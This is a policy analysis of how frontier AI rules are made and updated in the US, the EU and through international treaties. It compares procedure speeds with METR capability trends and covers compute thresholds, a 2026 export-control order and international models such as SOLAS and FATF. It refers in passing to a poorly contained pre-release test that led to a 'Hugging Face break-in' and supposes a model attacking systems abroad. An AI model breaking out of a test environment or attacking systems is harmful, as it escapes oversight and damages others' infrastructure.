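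Defenders of state power also worry about who would enforce a single federal law. Bullock describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as generally sceptical of AI safety concerns. A ceiling would make Lutnick's department the main enforcer, and a future secretary could be stricter or more lenient. State attorneys general could bring cases when the department did not, as long as federal officials could not take those cases over.

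The security argument for federal control is harder for states to answer. Their laws already allow redactions and, on certain conditions, a federal report in place of a state one. These provisions reduce the risk of leaks but do not give state officials the intelligence they would need to write good rules on weapons or the theft of model weights. The case for federal control is convincing for those rules, even if states can sensibly regulate chatbots for children.

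Bullock proposes displacing state laws one issue at a time, and only where an equivalent federal duty replaces them. The July bill came close to this, but it would have displaced state laws before the federal duties were working. Congress could instead let each state duty lapse on the day its federal replacement begins to operate, and revive it if the federal duty expires. California's emergency office would then keep receiving incident reports until the Commerce Department was ready to take them.

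## Keeping the rule current as models change

A federal ceiling that lasted three years would stay in force through several generations of models. Other rules on frontier AI become outdated just as quickly, so drafters have to decide in advance who may change them and by what procedure. Faster procedures usually leave the decision to fewer people.

### How long each procedure takes

| Procedure | Who decides | Real case | Time |
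|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Commission alone | Guidelines on general-purpose models, from consultation in April 2025 to publication in July | 3 months |
| Amending a regulation | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | AI Act amendment, November 2025 to July 2026 | 8 months |
| Code of practice | Independent experts write it, Commission assesses it | AI Act code, September 2024 to July 2025 | 9 months |
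| Amending a directive | Parliament and Council, then 27 states | Postponement of companies' sustainability reports, February 2025 to the transposition deadline in December | 10 months |
| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Researchers' access to data under the Digital Services Act, from draft in October 2024 to entry into force in October 2025 | 12 months |
| US state statute | Legislature and governor | California's SB 53, January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 months |
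| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Standards for high-risk AI, requested in May 2023 | Over 38 months, and incomplete in July 2026 |
| US agency rulemaking | Agency, after public comment | 16 rules in a 2009 study by the Government Accountability Office | About 4 years on average |
| New regulation | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | AI Act, April 2021 to the first duties for general-purpose models in August 2025 | 51 months |

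Most of these times come from one case each, and politics affected several of them. The amendment took less time than the delegated act because legislators were working against a deadline. The directive on sustainability reports was also unusually fast. It only postponed duties, and legislators gave states about eight months to transpose it instead of the usual two years. Germany had not yet transposed the original directive, so it had no national duty to postpone.

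A delegated act is the EU's usual tool for changing a number or an annex without reopening the whole law. Under the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend that period by three months. Parliament can block the act with a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, and the Council can block it with a qualified majority. They rarely object, but in 2019 the Council blocked a delegated act that favoured Wi-Fi over 5G for communication between cars, four months after the Commission adopted it. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time.

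The treaty allows delegated acts only for non-essential parts of a law. The Commission can use one to change the figure of 10^25 operations, but it would take an amendment to bring all pre-release testing under the AI Act and close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

Guidelines are the quickest tool, and they have more influence than their legal status suggests. The threshold of 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model's basic duties is not in the AI Act. The Commission set it in its 2025 guidelines, after a month of consultation and without a vote in Parliament. EU judges can disregard guidelines, but few companies will spend years in court challenging them. The Commission can also be late, as when it missed its legal deadline of February 2026 for guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk.

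The first code of practice was ten weeks late, and its experts had to take account of comments from about a thousand participants. Revising it should now be simpler, because the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act. The stated reason was that codes have "limited legal effect". The drawback is that a company that dislikes a revised code can leave it and show compliance another way, as Meta already does.

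American agencies can skip most of the four years by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used one to require export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

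An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a rule without determining what the new version should be. The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026 limited its ban on state laws about model development to three years. However, the legislature may not act in time. A 2015 American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute, and Congress took six weeks to revive it. A review date that left the old rule in force would avoid such a gap, but it would remove most of the pressure to review the rule.

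### How the AI Act came to cover frontier models

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by intended use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. In its position of June 2023, Parliament added duties for foundation models. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. In December 2023, negotiators settled on the category of systemic risk and the threshold of 10^25 operations. By outside estimates, only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini Ultra exceeded that threshold at the time.

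The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. Some of that wait was deliberate, to give developers time to write their documentation and the AI Office time to hire people who could check it. When enforcement began, about 18 models were above the threshold, by the count CSIS used.

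ChatGPT happened to appear while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, so legislators could add a chapter on general-purpose AI models without starting a new procedure. If they had finished the law in the summer of 2022, they would have needed an amendment to cover the models that now worry governments most. If the Act had been a directive, they would then also have had to wait for 27 member states to write the amendment into national law.

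### The 2026 amendment

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. According to the European Parliament's resolution, the Council committed on 13 May to accept the negotiated text, and Parliament voted for it on 16 June. The Council approved it on 29 June. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July.

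The postponement entered into force six days before the duties for the first group of high-risk AI systems would have started. An EU regulation normally enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August, so the duties would have applied for eleven days before the postponement took effect. Legislators shortened the period to three days "as a matter of urgency".

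| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, for instance in recruitment or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| States must have a supervised test environment for AI (a regulatory sandbox) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

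The amendment did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns businesses against treating it as a general pause.

The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the Council dropped that condition and kept the latest dates, which gave companies a fixed date to plan for. But if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027 between enforcing duties that few companies know how to meet and postponing them a second time.

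The amendment also rewarded companies that had waited. A recruitment firm that spent money to be ready by August 2026 must now compete for 16 months with firms that spent nothing. The firms that waited may reasonably guess that the next deadline will move too.

Legislators agreed easily on postponement, but they also used the eight months to add a ban that the Commission had not proposed. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child abuse, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. According to the amendment's preamble, the reason for the ban is the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act was adopted. This was quick for a full legislative procedure, and the ban applies to companies in all 27 member states from the same day.

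### Procedures measured in doublings

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then tests the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time a task takes. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

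The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that pace holds, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over a procedure that lasts t months. The last column of the table instead uses a doubling time of seven months, the slow end of the long-run trend that METR (2026) reported in January.

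| Procedure | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual transposition period of a directive | 24 | 6.7 | About 100-fold | 11-fold |
| Yearly review of a definition | 12 | 3.3 | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Amendment like that of 2026 | 8 | 2.2 | 4.7-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Objection period for a delegated act | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |

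If Parliament and the Council adopted a directive when the best model had a 27-hour horizon, the best model would have a horizon of about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work, by the transposition deadline two years later. National officials would have spent those two years writing laws based on a text about models that nobody used any more. Even at the slower pace, the horizon would have grown to about 300 hours.

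The doubling time in this calculation is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human times that METR uses. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same 10% margin applies to the November figure, growth over a transposition period would be between about 67-fold and 170-fold. The difference hardly matters to a drafter, because the text would be out of date in either case.

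Equal multiples of growth in a model's time horizon do not always mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A model's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so the distortion matters more for the early history of the trend than for today's models.

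Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared horizons inferred from general benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. Naam reconstructed the trend figures rather than using METR's own measurements, but METR has also said that its tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, while ordinary work is messier. The 3.6-month figure is therefore not a reliable guide to how soon AI will do a civil servant's job.

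The figure also does not measure danger, so a model with a hundredfold longer horizon is not a hundred times more dangerous. METR's tasks provide little evidence about biology, and horizons vary widely between fields. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. Harm also depends on a model's safeguards, who can use it and how well the targets defend themselves. Risk can rise sharply after a small gain in ability. If a cyberattack has ten steps and a model can manage nine, a small improvement may matter more than several earlier doublings of its horizon.

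Comparing the time a law takes to come into effect with the pace of AI progress gives a rough idea of how outdated the legislature's understanding of the technology will be by then. This does the most damage to provisions that describe models, such as a threshold, a list of dangerous abilities or a required test. A duty to report deaths within ten days does not go out of date when the length of tasks that models can complete doubles.

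### Compute thresholds and who can move them

Both the EU and the American states use training compute to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Developers know the figure before release and can plan for it, and an authority can apply it without an agreed theory of risk. But compute is becoming a less reliable measure of ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, performance that took 10^25 operations to reach when legislators signed the AI Act in June 2024 would take about 7×10^23 in December 2026. The newer model would be just as capable, but its developer would have only the basic duties unless the Commission designated the model individually.

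Developers also make models more capable by letting them reason for longer before they answer, which adds nothing to training compute. If outside estimates are right, the states' threshold of 10^26 operations already looks badly placed. The three models that Epoch AI estimated to be above it in May 2026 included GPT-4.5, from February 2025, but none of the more capable models OpenAI had released since.

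The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. These reasons arguably support opposite changes. Better algorithms let a smaller training run produce a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware brings more ordinary models above it, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission had not changed the threshold by July 2026. It would first have to decide whether the category is meant to cover the few most advanced models at any time or every model above a fixed level of danger.

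American drafters have relied on regular reviews of definitions. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update terms such as "frontier model". The recommendation does not itself change the law. If the legislature then takes as long as it did with SB 53, a new definition will apply a year after the department recommends it, and models' time horizons on METR's tasks will have grown tenfold by then.

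The Obernolte-Trahan draft contained a similar review by the head of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, starting by January 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the June draft, the first recommendation could have come a year or more after the law passed. The draft also let the Secretary of Commerce write rules to carry out the law, for example on when a change to a model is "substantial" enough to trigger new duties. This power is more useful than the review because the department could act on what it learned without going back to Congress. New York's law also provides for rulemaking.

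A single number is a poor proxy for danger under any of these arrangements. A drafter could keep the number as a first filter and let the authority add or remove individual models if it gives reasons. The Commission can already do this under the AI Act.

### Principles and detailed rules

Laws with fewer details go out of date more slowly, as the long life of the EU's product safety requirements suggests. The AI Act likewise leaves the details of its duties for frontier models to a code of practice, whose drafters can revise it without a vote in Parliament.

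Measurement methods written into law can quickly go out of date. By May 2026, METR was warning that its time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. If a law had imposed extra duties on every model with a time horizon above 20 hours "as measured by METR's task suite", it would have stopped working that month. METR built harder tasks and had new results by November, but a legislature could hardly have updated the law that quickly.

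Under a vague rule, a developer that has to "reduce" risk cannot tell how much reduction is enough, and an authority that wants to fine it must first persuade a judge that the answer was clear beforehand. EU courts insist on legal certainty, meaning that people must be able to know what the law requires of them, and they apply this principle most strictly to penalties. A rule with a number is easier to obey and enforce, but companies can comply with the number while defeating the rule's purpose, for instance by stopping a training run just below 10^26 operations.

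The European Union's new ban on nudification apps combines the two approaches. It defines the forbidden images closely, and its preamble even discusses cartoons and individual intimate body parts. But its standard for safeguards is open. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The preamble lists current methods as examples, such as refusal training and output filters. When researchers invent a better filter, the standard companies must meet rises without any official action. For frontier AI, this would work well wherever experts agree on the best available method, as they more or less do on securing model weights. It would work badly for loss of control, where no accepted method exists and developers could argue that very little is state of the art.

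Drafters can also choose what triggers a new assessment. The state laws require large developers to review their safety frameworks once a year, and the June draft copied this, but a year is a long time at the current pace of development. The draft's other triggers were better because they followed events, which lets duties keep pace with the models without any change to the law. A developer had to publish a new transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, and the head of CAISI could order an extra audit after an incident. Outside verifiers might also have had to supplement their reports if a model turned out to have unexpected abilities.

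### The export-control order of June 2026

The fastest change of the year came outside these procedures. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Within days, Heath (2026) criticised it in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which Anthropic was able to restore on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

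*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licence requirement. By October the government had still not published the framework. Developers were not certain which models it covered, and it was unclear whether it stopped them from sharing a model with foreign governments, which matters to the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework.

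The order had advantages. It took effect at once, while the AI Office sent its first letters 22 days after its powers began. It lasted 19 days, so a mistake in it would have done less harm than a bad statute. Officials can also have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of why a model is dangerous may help someone misuse it.

A regulator can keep a test secret without keeping the standard secret. The Commission's evaluation procedure, for example, is public but lets testers hide their questions from the developer. After 12 June, no other company could work out what Anthropic should have done to keep its models on sale, so companies learned nothing about safety from the order, only that they should stay on good terms with the Commerce Department. Such an order is also hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual duty to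 invite public comment and from the ordinary route to court, which leaves mainly constitutional claims.

Many companies had backed the Trump administration because it promised to leave them alone. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some in the industry now wanted regulation like President Biden's. His 2023 executive order had at least set a specific threshold, requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. But that order wasn't stable either, as Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

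Speed is therefore a weak argument for rule by executive order in the long run. A rule that one official can impose in a day can disappear as quickly, and a developer that expects this will not spend much on compliance. Companies expect rules made through slow procedures to last. The AI Act took five years to reach enforcement, but by August 2026 six large developers had signed its whole code of practice.

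A legislature can still include an emergency power in a statute. The statute would name the abilities or events that justify an order, such as evidence that a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon. It would require written reasons within days, with any secret parts shown only to judges, and it would end the order after perhaps 30 days unless the authority opened a formal case. The Anthropic order would have fallen well within such a limit.

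EU farm policy already has a procedure for urgent changes to general rules. Two weeks after Russia banned European fruit in August 2014, the Commission adopted support measures for peach growers through an urgent delegated act, which applies immediately and lapses if Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act has no such procedure. With one, the Commission could lower the compute threshold as soon as it saw the need, and the new threshold would apply while Parliament and the Council had their three months to object.

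## Binding countries that share no legislature

An urgent delegated act can bind 27 countries within days because all have accepted a common lawmaker and a common court. National judges apply EU law directly and put it above their own because of Court of Justice rulings in 1963 and 1964. Without that court, judges in each country would decide for themselves what the common text meant and whether it applied.

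Few other groups of countries have bound their members to common rules as tightly as the EU. The closest match is OHADA, an organisation of 17 mostly French-speaking African states that writes common business law. Its Uniform Acts apply directly in every member state and override conflicting national law, and a common court in Abidjan makes the final rulings on them. Most of these states already had similar legal systems, inherited from France. The two countries that host nearly all frontier developers have accepted nothing comparable. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it.

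Other countries have to use treaties. A government signs the text and later ratifies it, usually after its parliament has approved. In the United States, a treaty normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Courts in a few countries, such as the Netherlands, apply some treaty provisions directly, but in Britain a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament passes an act. A treaty on frontier AI would work much like a directive, because most states would have to write their own law to carry it out. It would face the same delays, usually without a deadline or a court that can fine states that are late.

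### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026, the EU and 20 countries had signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Albania was the latest to sign, in June (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026, according to a separate Council of Europe notice (2026).

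The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so four more signatories have to ratify. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fourth ratified on 10 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May, nearly two years and eight months after the first signatures.

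China is not on the list and could not join simply by signing. Under the treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024), countries that took no part in the negotiations can accede only by invitation, once the convention is in force and all its parties agree.

The convention requires parties to adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". The explanatory report of the Council of Europe (2024) says this gives them a "margin of flexibility" in how they carry the convention out. A party may decide that its existing laws are enough, and non-binding guidance can count as a measure.

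| | EU directive | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| States bound | All member states, including those that voted against | Only those that ratify |
| Deadline for national measures | Usually two years | None |
| Acceptable national measures | Binding law | New or existing law, or non-binding measures |
| If a state does too little | The Commission can sue and the Court can fine | The state reports to the other parties, and they settle disputes by negotiation |
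| Changing the text | Parliament and Council | Every party must accept |
| Leaving | Only by leaving the EU | About three months' notice |

The convention gives countries the most discretion over private companies, the area that matters most for frontier AI. Its principles apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this scope to the setting in which governments negotiated. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted the unequal treatment, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*,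 and CAIDP saw a potentially significant loophole.

A government could therefore ratify the convention, declare that its existing consumer law covers AI companies, and place no new duty on a frontier developer. The convention also does not cover national defence, and it lets parties exclude their national security interests. A federal state may limit its obligations to what its constitution lets the central government do. If the United States did this, the federal government would only have to recommend the remaining provisions to the states.

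The convention may reach further than the AI Act on testing before release. It exempts research on unreleased systems unless they are tested in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A poorly contained test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in could meet that description. But if governments disagreed about this, no court would settle it, because the European Court of Human Rights has no role in disputes over the convention.

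### Amendments that take effect unless states object

The requirement that every party accept an amendment would make the convention very hard to update. Shipping had a milder version of this problem. Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties accepted it. Amendments adopted in the late 1960s never got enough acceptances.

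Under the 1974 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), amendments to the technical annex no longer need explicit acceptance and take effect unless enough parties object, a procedure called tacit acceptance. A committee of the International Maritime Organization adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority and sets a period of at least one year for objections. The amendment is accepted unless more than a third of the parties object, or the objecting parties together hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

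After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used the procedure to make ships and ports appoint security officers and write security plans. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and these took effect on 1 July 2004. Most parties still had to change national law, but they had a common deadline. Port inspectors do much of the enforcement. An inspector in Rotterdam can detain an unsafe ship registered in Panama, and ships from countries outside the treaty get no better treatment.

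An AI treaty could put its compute threshold, list of required tests and definition of an incident into such an annex. The 18-month minimum is shorter than a directive's usual transposition period, but models' time horizons would still grow about 32-fold in that time if they kept growing at the rate METR currently estimates. Drafters would also have to replace tonnage as the measure for weighting objections, and if they chose computing power, the United States could probably block any amendment alone.

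### Peer review and agreed standards

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty. It publishes 40 recommendations, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them. Experts from other countries visit each jurisdiction and grade its laws and how well they work. The task force puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" until they fix the problems, and it asks members to take countermeasures against the worst.

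Banks respond to a listing by asking more questions about payments from the country or refusing them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing cuts capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. The exact figure is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that put investors off. Pakistan passed a series of laws to get off the list, which it left in 2022 after four years.

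Peer review puts less pressure on powerful countries. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but never put it on the grey list. In 2021 Congress passed a law to close the gap, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Peer review of frontier AI would have the same problem, since the country with the most AI development to review would also be the hardest to punish.

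The Basel Committee sets standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Its members are central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU. The standards have no legal force until each member writes them into its own law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) counts building the same standards into several countries' rules as a form of "regulatory interoperability".

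Over a hundred countries adopted the Basel Committee's first capital standard, from 1988, far more than its membership. Adoption of its more recent standards has been mixed. In December 2017 members agreed on the last part of the Basel III standards, to take effect in 2022, and later postponed it to 2023. The EU began to apply most of it in 2025, and Britain postponed it to 2027. American regulators proposed rules in 2023 and announced a year later that they would rewrite them. In 2014 the committee's reviewers had judged the EU "materially non-compliant" with an earlier part of the standards, but they could not impose a penalty.

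An expert committee could write a common method for testing whether an AI model helps with cyberattacks, and national regulators could then require it. A network of government AI testing bodies already exists, but most countries lack a regulator that could require such tests. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the 20 jurisdictions they studied have the power to act on their results.

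### Recognising one another's checks

Countries can also keep their own rules and accept each other's inspections, an arrangement called mutual recognition. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, so that they would not both have to inspect the same plant. The part on medicines became fully operational only in 2019, after each side had spent years assessing the other's inspectors.

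Recognition also lasts only while regulators trust each other's work. European aviation authorities relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, they insisted on their own review and cleared the aircraft to fly again two months after the Americans did.

Governments so far have little to recognise in each other's rules for frontier models. Among the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which exclude the United States and China, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

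### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a scheme that combines several of these devices. An international organisation would set minimum standards for how countries oversee civilian AI, audit countries against those standards, and certify those that meet them. Licensing companies or models would remain the job of national regulators. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries.

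The proposal draws on the FATF and the international bodies for aviation and shipping, all of which audit states. Its trade limits have a precedent in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. Parties may not trade those chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which gave outsiders a reason to join, and every country eventually did. The parties can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the reduction schedules for chemicals already listed, and the change binds all parties. This is about as close to an EU regulation as a worldwide treaty has come.

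Certification makes a treaty harder to ignore than other treaties are, because a country that stays out loses something. The import ban would be easiest to enforce on AI services sold directly to customers and much harder on everything else. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for banned chemicals, but they can't tell from inspecting a car which AI model helped design it.

The ban on exporting chips looks stronger because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan dominate the supply chain. But it would work only if the United States took part, because other countries could not credibly threaten to withhold chips that American companies design. Even then, the scheme would not cover military uses of AI.

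### EU rules beyond the EU

The EU can affect companies abroad without an agreement between governments. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. A company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules, and often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to operate differently in Europe. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, its regulator competent and its rules strict. The people the rules protect must be unable to move away, and the company must find it impractical to make different products for different markets.

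Frontier AI only partly meets the last condition, given the earlier dispute about whether companies can divide their compliance. A further limit is that a company can leave Europe out. In 2024 Meta released models that could process images, but the licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using them. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, mainly over the use of personal data. Other companies have released new AI products in Europe months later than elsewhere.

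A developer that withholds a model from Europe loses European revenue, which deters withholding, but Europe also loses access to the model. If a new model finds software flaws that older ones miss, European banks will want it as soon as their attackers have something similar, and the Commission will be under pressure to make its release easy. The political scientist Anton Leicht, as reported by Schwab and colleagues, argues that the EU's influence abroad depended on technology rules that attracted little political attention, and that this is no longer the case.

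Withholding a model from Europe does not protect Europeans from it, since a model that its developer uses only inside the United States can still break into a server in Lyon. The American government can also keep a model out of Europe, as it did with an export-control order in June 2026.

Other countries can copy EU law into their own, which is the slower form of the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that 16 address at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions they found are in binding law. Some countries may soon go further, since Schwab and colleagues rank drafts from Kenya and Nigeria among the group's most demanding for developers.

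### The proposals of late 2026

Governments began several efforts after the summer's incidents. On 22 September, 20 countries issued a joint statement at the UN calling for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). On 9 November, France's president launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

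On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported. The EU is also seeking a global pact. Brussels hopes the idea will be better received now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress, according to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report. Henna Virkkunen is pursuing the pact on the Commission's behalf through the G7, the G20 and the UN. EU leaders will return to the subject in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

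Canada wants a Technology Stability Board. *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was already discussing a safety organisation with foreign counterparts in September. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) gives no start date but reports Solomon's view that the board must come very quickly. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board has no treaty and cannot bind anyone. It publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would threaten the world economy, and national regulators then make those banks hold extra capital. A board for AI could list the most dangerous models in the same way, but national regulators would have to act on the list.

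| Proposal | Nearest device | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| UN framework within a year | A framework treaty like the Council of Europe's, if states make it binding | No agreed content |
| EU's global pact | A treaty, possibly with duties modelled on the AI Act | American consent |
| Paris Call | A voluntary code of practice, with no review of who keeps to it | Deadlines and limits |
| Technology Stability Board | Peer review and agreed standards, as in finance | Regulators able to apply them |

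The American alternative is Pax Silica, an alliance on AI supply chains that Washington wants to turn into a wider economic security pact. It includes some of the countries that a certification scheme would need for its chip controls, but it has a different purpose. EU governments object to vague definitions and fear the pact would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

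### Agreements without the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China has given up little so far by supporting cooperation, since no current proposal would let foreigners inspect a Chinese laboratory.

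Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails, and concludes that it needs both the United States and China on board. That is right for any rule about training, because a treaty without them would leave out nearly every company that trains frontier models. A deal with only one of them would be fragile. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that put leading Chinese models about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. American officials would treat a pause longer than that as giving China the lead.

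Countries without frontier developers can still control what their own people and companies buy. If the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan required the same tests before a model went on sale, a developer would have to pass them or give up several of the world's largest markets. This would strengthen the Brussels effect, because a developer would find it harder to give up all of these markets than to give up only Europe.

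American states can also link their rules to those of foreign governments. The Constitution bars them from making treaties, but California linked its carbon market to Quebec's in 2014, with each side passing its own rules and accepting the other's permits. The Trump administration sued in 2019, and a federal court ruled for California the next year. California could accept a European incident report on similar terms. New York and Illinois have frontier laws similar enough to California's that they could probably do the same, unless Congress preempted all three laws.

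Washington might accept a duty to warn other governments more easily than a common regulator. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention that obliges a country to notify others of a nuclear accident whose fallout could reach them. The convention entered into force that October and did not require the two countries to agree on how to run a reactor. Under a similar treaty for AI, a government that learned of a model attacking systems abroad would have to tell the affected countries within hours. An American official could support that treaty while opposing every safety rule in the AI Act.
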